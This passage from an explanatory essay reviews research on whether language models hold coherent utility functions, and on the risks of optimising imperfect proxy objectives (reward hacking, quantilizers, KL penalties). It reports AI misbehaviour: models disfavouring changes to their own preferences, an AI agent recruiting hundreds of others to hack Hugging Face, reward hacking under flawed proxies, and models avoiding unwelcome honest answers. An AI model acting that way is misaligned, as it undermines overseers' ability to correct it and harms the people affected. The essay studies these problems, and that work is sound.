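where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the kayak's mean is one unit above the fry cook's job and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers concentrated on pairs with similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons. They then tested whether the fitted utilities predicted answers they had held back.

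The predictions became more accurate as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Several other measures also improved.

| Property | How the researchers measured it | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | how firmly a model favours one option across both orders | firmer |
| Transitivity | how often three random outcomes form a cycle | below 1% in the largest |
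| Expected utility | gap between a gamble's fitted utility and the average of its prizes | smaller |
| Valuing means to an end | how well the utilities of early stages match what they lead to | better match |
| Maximising in free answers | how often the model names its highest-utility option | over 60% in the largest |

A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers for a triple are cycles. A rate below 1% is therefore impressive, but 500 outcomes form nearly 21 million triples, so a rate of 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles.

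The result about gambles is also better evidence than it may seem, because the method did not guarantee it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from choices between gambles, so a gamble's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities by construction. Here the utilities come from how reliably a model picks one sure outcome over another, so the two could have differed. The models also did fairly well when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by the chances the models gave them.

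Mazeika and colleagues tested rewording most thoroughly on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models, so the pattern is probably not just an artefact of the fitting.

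Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed substantially. This resembles the resistance to new goals that Soares and colleagues predicted, but the researchers point out that it doesn't show models resist changes.

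### What a forced choice builds in

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it is unable to compare the options. If it picks each one half the time, the fitted utilities will be equal, whether the model is indifferent between the options or unable to compare them. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by slightly improving one option, but their measure of completeness tests only how decisive a model is.

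Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as expressing indifference, because counting such answers as an even split made the utilities fit much better. But an even split would also represent a gap in the models' preferences, so the better fit doesn't show that the models are indifferent.

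*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. This doesn't prove that their preferences have gaps, because someone with a complete ranking of detailed outcomes could reasonably say "Depends" when asked to compare truthfulness with privacy in general. But some models remained neutral even when given particular dilemmas. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models did so in nearly every case, while the Llama models mostly picked a side.

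Allowing neutral answers also changed how well a model's general values predicted its choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both settings. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral about general values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, because the researchers excluded the neutral answers, which left only its firmer priorities. When models could be neutral in both settings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them because few decisive answers remained. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many models do not express a clean ranking of all the values.

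### Tests on newer models

The basic finding holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

A good fit to one list of outcomes may not extend to small changes in that list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 other outcomes. A model's preferences form a cycle if, for example, it prefers the recovery of three endangered species to a new library, five recoveries to three, and the library to five recoveries.

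When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. But when they compared every step of a ladder with one other outcome, their choices moved in the right direction or stayed the same at every step in only 59.5% of cases on average. Larger models were not consistently better, though letting a model reason before answering usually helped.

| Model | Ladders without a reversal, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
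|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict, because one small reversal among six steps is enough to fail. If reversals were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a reversal at about one step in twelve. The test is also lenient, because a model passes if the improvements have no effect on its choices. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 passed in 80.1% of cases but showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58.0%, so in at least 22% of cases it passed without such a trend. Either a preferential gap or a preference too strong for the improvements to overturn could produce such a flat result.

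Numerical judgments can be inconsistent too. If a model estimates that a person would pay £50 for a lamp and £30 for a clock, it should estimate that they would pay £20 to exchange the clock for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested relations of this kind and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging another person's preferences, so the result matters most for designers who want a model to estimate what its user wants.

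### Several rankings in one model

A model's choices can form a cycle even if each answer comes from a consistent ranking, because different answers may come from different rankings. Majority voting gave the company board cyclic preferences in the same way.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, people at risk from a runaway car, the populations of cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. The inconsistencies persisted even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

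Their statistical test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. A single utility scale implies this if every option has the same amount of random noise, but *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.02, 0.02 and 4. The model then picks A over B 99% of the time but A over C only 69% of the time, although it has a single ranking. So failing the test doesn't refute the utility model in *Utility Engineering*, though unequal noise cannot explain a cycle like the one about the athlete.

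Mixtures of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about the runaway car took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe, while Gemma 4 31B's took only one. Gemma 4's choices about the jokes took about three. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit gave essentially all the weight to one ranking, so something other than a mixture of rankings must cause the remaining inconsistencies in those cases. Chawla and colleagues also found inconsistent answers to the questions about cities and isotopes, which have correct answers, so choosing in a cycle doesn't always indicate conflicting values.

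### Whether the answers predict actions

*Utility Engineering* relied mainly on what models said they preferred. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) adopts the economists' distinction between stated preferences and those revealed by choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the choices *Alignment Revisited* treated as revealed preferences were still hypothetical, such as what to do about a runaway trolley. A model's choice may also depend on how much the question spells out. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested whether models changed their decisions in everyday dilemmas when the researchers named the values behind each option. Larger models were usually more consistent.

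Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

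More capable models made fewer cyclic choices when the tasks were questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. Without them, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

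Wang and colleagues prefer not to exclude the biased models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika and colleagues would treat the bias as indifference. If a model takes the first option only when it has no preference, nobody can exploit the habit. But if it also does so when the first option is slightly worse, someone who controls the order of the options can lead it through a series of such choices to a much worse one.

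Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes motivate a model to do better work. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. A panel of other models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
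|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks highly, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal for greater effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. The appeal for effort improved the entries, so the models had not been doing their best. This counts against the explanation that both prizes produced equally good work because a maximiser does its best for any outcome it values when effort has no downside. The last row shows that the models did not simply ignore the promised outcomes, although they may have been responding to harmful content because of their safety training. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere.

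Their experiment covers only the quality of written work. They cite earlier research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and some of their refusals. Even when giving open-ended answers in *Utility Engineering*, the largest models failed to name their highest-utility option up to 40% of the time.

### Two accounts of an agent

Levine sets out two mathematical accounts of agency. In both, the agent has a model of the world, forms beliefs about what it cannot see, and chooses a policy. A utility maximiser updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes's rule and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. An active predictor uses the best approximation it can find among a limited family of beliefs. Its goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to what it wants to observe. It chooses the policy π with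 the lowest score

F(π) = the sum, over time, of E[−log g(x)] − I(z; x).

Here x is the observation at each step and z is the hidden state of the world. The first term is the average surprise of the observations, measured against the goal. The second, I, is the information the agent expects to gain about z from x. Without the second term, the agent would maximise expected utility, with log g(x) as the utility of each observation.

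The information term can change the choice. Suppose an agent's goal gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. One room is certainly warm. Another is warm only if its boiler works, which is 80% likely, and entering the room reveals whether it does. Using natural logarithms, the first room scores 0.11. The second has an average surprise of 0.54 and yields 0.50 units of information, so it scores 0.04. The active predictor enters the second room, which has the lower score, even if it will never use the information. A maximiser with log g as its utility function enters the first.

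A room that is certain to be cold scores 2.30, so the active predictor does better in the uncertain room than in one certain to be warm or certain to be cold. This violates independence, as the parent's coin toss did. If capable systems resemble active predictors, they need not converge on a utility function over observations, however good their predictions become.

Language models are first trained as predictors in a narrower sense. In this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in human writing, which minimises its average surprise at the text. It can do this without wanting anything. If it predicted perfectly, its answers to a question about values would reflect the mixture of people who might have written them, so we would expect several rankings and some cycles. Later training rewards particular behaviour, and on the maximiser account we would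 expect this to make the model's choices more consistent and more closely tied to the rewarded goal.

Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining makes a model's preferences more consistent. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, 10.1% of ladders were free of reversals for a version of GLM-4.5 that had received only pretraining, compared with over 70% for the fully trained versions. But they scored the pretrained-only version by the exact probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny drop counted as a reversal. For the other models they counted actual choices, which often stayed the same from one step to the next.

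The link to the rewarded goal is weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for tedious work, yet the models avoid it when they can. Because Wang and colleagues did not compare their models with pretrained versions, they couldn't tell which stage of training produced the aversion. The aversion still fits Levine's warning that an agent trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal.

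A system can also pursue a goal effectively without a stable ranking of outcomes. Levine describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent gave hundreds of other agents the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it. A questionnaire about kayaks and global poverty could hardly have predicted this, because the goal came from the agents' situation.

### How far the models have converged

Capable language models come fairly close to a single ranking when researchers fix the list of outcomes and require an answer. This supports the prediction that preferences become more transitive, though transitivity does not improve steadily with size in the series of models tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those tested, and the tests differ so much that a trend across them is hard to extrapolate.

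The evidence for completeness is much weaker, because forced-choice questions assume it and many models decline to choose when allowed to. Thornley's second and third theorems about shutdown require completeness, so the good fit reported in *Utility Engineering* does not show that the theorems apply to today's models.

The results also don't show that pressure to avoid exploitation caused the consistency. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models also became more alike. The coherence argument doesn't predict this, because any consistent ranking would protect an agent from money pumps. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models learned similar values from overlapping training text. If so, systems that learn mostly by trial and error might develop quite different preferences, or less consistent ones.

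Developers can also considerably change what a model with approximate utilities prefers. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the share of open-ended answers in which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so the new preferences guided its answers no better than the old ones had.

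## How much is lost when the specification is nearly right

Training can bring a model's preferences closer to those of the people it serves, but no known method makes them match exactly. The practical importance of the impossibility arguments therefore depends on how much damage a slightly wrong objective can do.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue that alignment is impossible may mean any of three things:

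- no specification of what people want is exact;
- nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI system is aligned;
- no aligned AI system can exist.

The arguments about populations, incomparable careers and changing models of the world mostly support the claim about exactness, and that claim implies neither of the others. An inexact specification can still be good enough for its purpose, just as a road map without footpaths can still get a driver to the right town. A system could also be aligned without anyone being able to prove it.

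The prize discussed in *If We Had Known the Atmosphere Would Ignite* was for a proof that nobody can guarantee alignment at ever higher levels of intelligence. The person who proposed it accepted that aligned systems can exist, and gave working thermostats as an example. Several participants in the discussion expected such a proof to resemble Turing's result about halting. One of them objected that such a result would be too weak. No procedure can determine whether every program halts, but anyone can prove that a program that only counts to ten will halt, and the participant thought nearly all useful software was similarly tractable. Developers need only one system that passes a test, rather than a test that works on every possible AI system, so the proof would have to show that nobody can verify even a single aligned system. The participant knew of no result like that.

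The same participant doubted that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop a developer who was 99.9% sure. That much confidence is less reassuring when many developers rely on it. If a thousand systems each had an independent 99.9% chance of being aligned, the chance that all were aligned would be about 37%.

### Would the argument rule out trustworthy people?

One objection to the claim that no aligned system can exist is that the argument from choice also applies to people. If having preferences over outcomes made an agent untrustworthy, nobody could trust a nurse or a babysitter, but many of them deserve trust. One participant in the discussion proposed building an aligned system by simulating the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. Another argued that someone whose wishes contradict each other won't get what they want even without AI, and that if the wishes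 are consistent, the person's own brain shows that matter can be arranged to want those things.

The proposer of the prize replied, reasonably, that a moral person with greater capabilities would face new temptations and could do more damage, so the simulation might stop being aligned at 20,000 or 30,000 times normal speed. A treasurer who has looked after a village club's £500 for thirty years has given little evidence of how she would run a central bank. Other members check her accounts and can replace her, and if she misjudges what they want, they lose at most £500.

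The reply weakens the evidence from human beings, but it also abandons the original argument, because the danger now comes from combining an error with a lot of power rather than from having preferences. Nobody has proved that every agent must fail at some level of power. Thorstad's distinction between imperfect and catastrophic agents still holds, but we need to know how the harm from a given error grows as the agent gets better at pursuing its objective.

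### Leaving something out of the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a robot whose objective omits something people care about. In their model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's objective is a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. The robot changes the world step by step, either raising the proxy to its maximum or raising it without limit. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could have raised the proxy further by sacrificing a little more of that attribute.

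Suppose people have 10 units of resources to split between x and y. The true value of a split is ln x + ln y, but the proxy counts only x.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts at (1, 9), it raises the true value until it reaches an even split, so the proxy would look good in early tests. By (9, 1) it has undone all the improvement. The next 0.99 units of x lower the true value by 4.5, and each further tenfold drop in y lowers it by roughly another 2.3.

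Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any such proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each extra unit of a good adds less value than the last, or uses up more resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

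The example is much less alarming if either condition is removed. If the true value were x + y, the robot could move everything to x and nobody would lose anything. If y could not fall below 1, the true value could fall at most about 1.02 below its maximum. So an omission is disastrous only if people badly need some minimum amount of the omitted good and the robot can take it away.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality in the proxy. Diversity is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being is much harder. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each,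 and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The highest possible total is 20, with all four at 5. If none of the four can go below zero, fully optimising the proxy lowers the total to about 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than when they started, though the loss is limited.

### Changing the objective along the way

A designer could require the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any improvement in a suitable proxy is then a real improvement. But it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

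People could instead keep updating the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that it should always contain the attributes to which a little more of the limited resources would currently add the most value. In the example, that attribute is x at (1, 9). Suppose people check each time the robot has moved 3 units. At (4, 6) the true value has risen to 3.18, and they let the robot continue. At (7, 3) the value has fallen to 3.04, and they tell the robot to increase y instead. If they had waited until the robot had moved 9 units, no y would have been left.

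This method works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check. The robot must also be efficient, meaning it gives up an omitted good only to get more of the goods the proxy includes. An inefficient robot might destroy most of y for a tiny gain in x, and the best protection against the worst such robot is to switch it off immediately. Finally, the robot must not stop people from changing its objective. Thornley's theorems give reason to doubt that a useful agent with complete preferences would meet this requirement by default.

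### Proxies that can never mislead

Designers would not need to intervene if improving the proxy could never lower the true value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is so. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher on the proxy than another but have a lower true value.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A clean kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms the proxy counts, so the proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

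Skalse and colleagues proved that safe proxies like this exist for any finite set of policies, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. These proxies are not constant, and they don't rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. To find one, we can gradually change the true reward into a different reward that reverses one of its comparisons. A comparison has to pass through a tie before it reverses. If we stop at the first tie, the proxy rates some policies equally that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse any comparison.

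However, designers need to know a lot about the true reward to recognise a safe proxy. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

The safe proxies also disappear if the robot can act at random. Suppose each room is worth 1 again and the proxy ignores the kitchen. One policy always cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9), but its true value is lower (1 against 1.9).

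Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment they consider, if all random policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The proof is simplest for agents that can choose a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and both are rescaled to give these policies scores of 10 and 0. Suppose also that another policy scores 6 on the true reward but 5 on the proxy. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.55, and the worst one otherwise, scores 5.5 on both. The proxy therefore ranks this mixture above the other policy, even though the mixture is worse on the true reward. To rule out all such reversals, every policy must have the same score on both scales.

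The theorem still applies to the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small variations in every direction.

The theorem counts every reversal, however small. In the proof's example, choosing the wrong policy loses 0.5 on a scale of 10, and an agent that fully optimised the proxy would find the truly best policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts behaviour an agent would be unlikely to discover, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size in future work, and they note that nobody has rigorously established that slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic.

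*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition of hackability from Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts from a proxy that is correlated with the true reward when the agent behaves in some familiar way. The proxy is hackable only if optimising it leads to worse results than the familiar behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions* proves that proxies corrected by its method are not hackable in this sense. Such a proxy is closer to what people usually mean by an acceptable specification, though the proof guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the familiar behaviour.

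Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed.

### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the agent's policies or limit how hard it optimises. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting optimisation with a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top tenth.

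Suppose there are 1,000 equally common actions, with proxy scores from 1 to 1,000. The action with the highest score also does 5,000 units of harm that the proxy does not measure.

| How the agent chooses | Average proxy score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Like an ordinary person | 500.5 | 5 |
| At random from the top tenth | 950.5 | 50 |
| At random from the top hundredth | 995.5 | 500 |
| Always the highest score | 1,000 | 5,000 |

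A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of actions makes no action more than ten times as likely as it ordinarily is. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times the ordinary level, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. In the table, most of the benefit comes from the first restriction, and each further restriction adds less to the score but multiplies the harm by ten.

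The same limit applies to unusually good actions. If only one ordinary action in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing it. To have an even chance, it would need to pick from the top two in a million, and its expected harm could then be 500,000 times the ordinary level. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well, not tasks that require a rare discovery.

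Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps and people take each step one time in ten, so they complete the plan by chance about once in a million attempts. An agent that chose from the top tenth at every step could complete it every time. If the agent instead chose between whole plans, it would be at most ten times as likely as people to carry out the harmful one, but good long plans might be very rare among those people ordinarily make.

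*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where designers would get a distribution of actions they could trust, and how they would choose the fraction. They might keep lowering the fraction as performance improved, until the system suddenly failed. A quantilizer also has no reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its work to a maximiser if ordinary people would almost never do so. That protection weakens as people more often delegate work to AI systems.

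Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, looked at true performance, which includes hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose one ordinary action in a hundred does 1,000 units of hidden harm and another does 1,000 units of hidden good. The two cancel out on average for a person who acts normally, but a quantilizer that samples from the tenth of actions with the highest proxy scores might keep the harmful action and discard the good one, for an expected loss of 100 units. Carey showed that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when there is a limit on how far the proxy score can fall below an action's true performance. If there is a limit only on how far the score can exceed true performance, either maximising the proxy or imitating people offers a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation offers a guarantee.

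Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised it leaned over and fell. The quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three games. But the hopping game was the only one in which a quantilizer clearly outperformed an agent that imitated people, and that quantilizer had to choose from the top hundredth to do so. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

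### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. They train the model to get a high score from a reward model, but subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its behaviour and that of the original model. *GARDO* (2025), which applies this method to image generators, gives the formula for the best policy:

p(x) = π(x) × e^(R(x)/β) / Z

Here π(x) is the original probability of output x, R(x) is its proxy reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two outputs were equally likely originally, the trained model favours the one with the higher proxy reward. With β = 1, if the proxy mistakenly scores one of them 5 points above the other, that output becomes about 148 times as likely. A quantilizer puts a fixed limit on how much more likely any output can become, but this method has no such limit unless the rewards are bounded.

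*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites a finding by Kwa and colleagues that the penalty on divergence from the original model can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls too slowly as its size grows. For example, suppose one answer in a million gets 10,000 points by mistake. A model that learned to give that answer once in a hundred times would raise its average score by about 100 points, with a divergence of only about 0.08. That is less than half the divergence caused by always generating two answers and keeping the better one. *Reward Shaping* proposes a training signal that always lies between 0 and 1, so the same change would raise the average by at most 0.01.

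A model trained to imitate people may also be a poor guide to what is ordinary. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that is penalised for departing from such a model. When something unprecedented happens, an ideal imitator can't predict with certainty how people would respond, so it gives some probability to simple behaviour that no person would choose. The agent can then switch, without a large penalty, to a simple policy that maximises the proxy. Training the imitator on more human behaviour reduces this problem extremely slowly. A quantilizer that drew its ordinary actions from the same imitator would have a similar weakness, because its guarantee is only relative to the imitator's distribution.

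Stronger penalties also have a drawback. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a penalty keeps the proxy accurate but limits how much the model can learn. The paper's method instead steers training towards solutions around which the proxy tends to be accurate. In the experiments of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents trained to stay close to trusted behaviour often could not both avoid hacking and learn the best policy. Agents trained with an alternative method, which examines each update to the agent before accepting it, did both.

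Designers may not need the penalty if they can keep the proxy from overrating actions. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without a penalty. The penalty greatly improved the results with an ordinary reward model, which may overrate unfamiliar answers, but made them worse with a reward model trained to be pessimistic about such answers. This fits Carey's finding that maximising a proxy can be the better choice when the proxy never overrates an action by much. Designers therefore have to know which way their proxy is likely to be wrong, including in situations that neither they nor the system has met.
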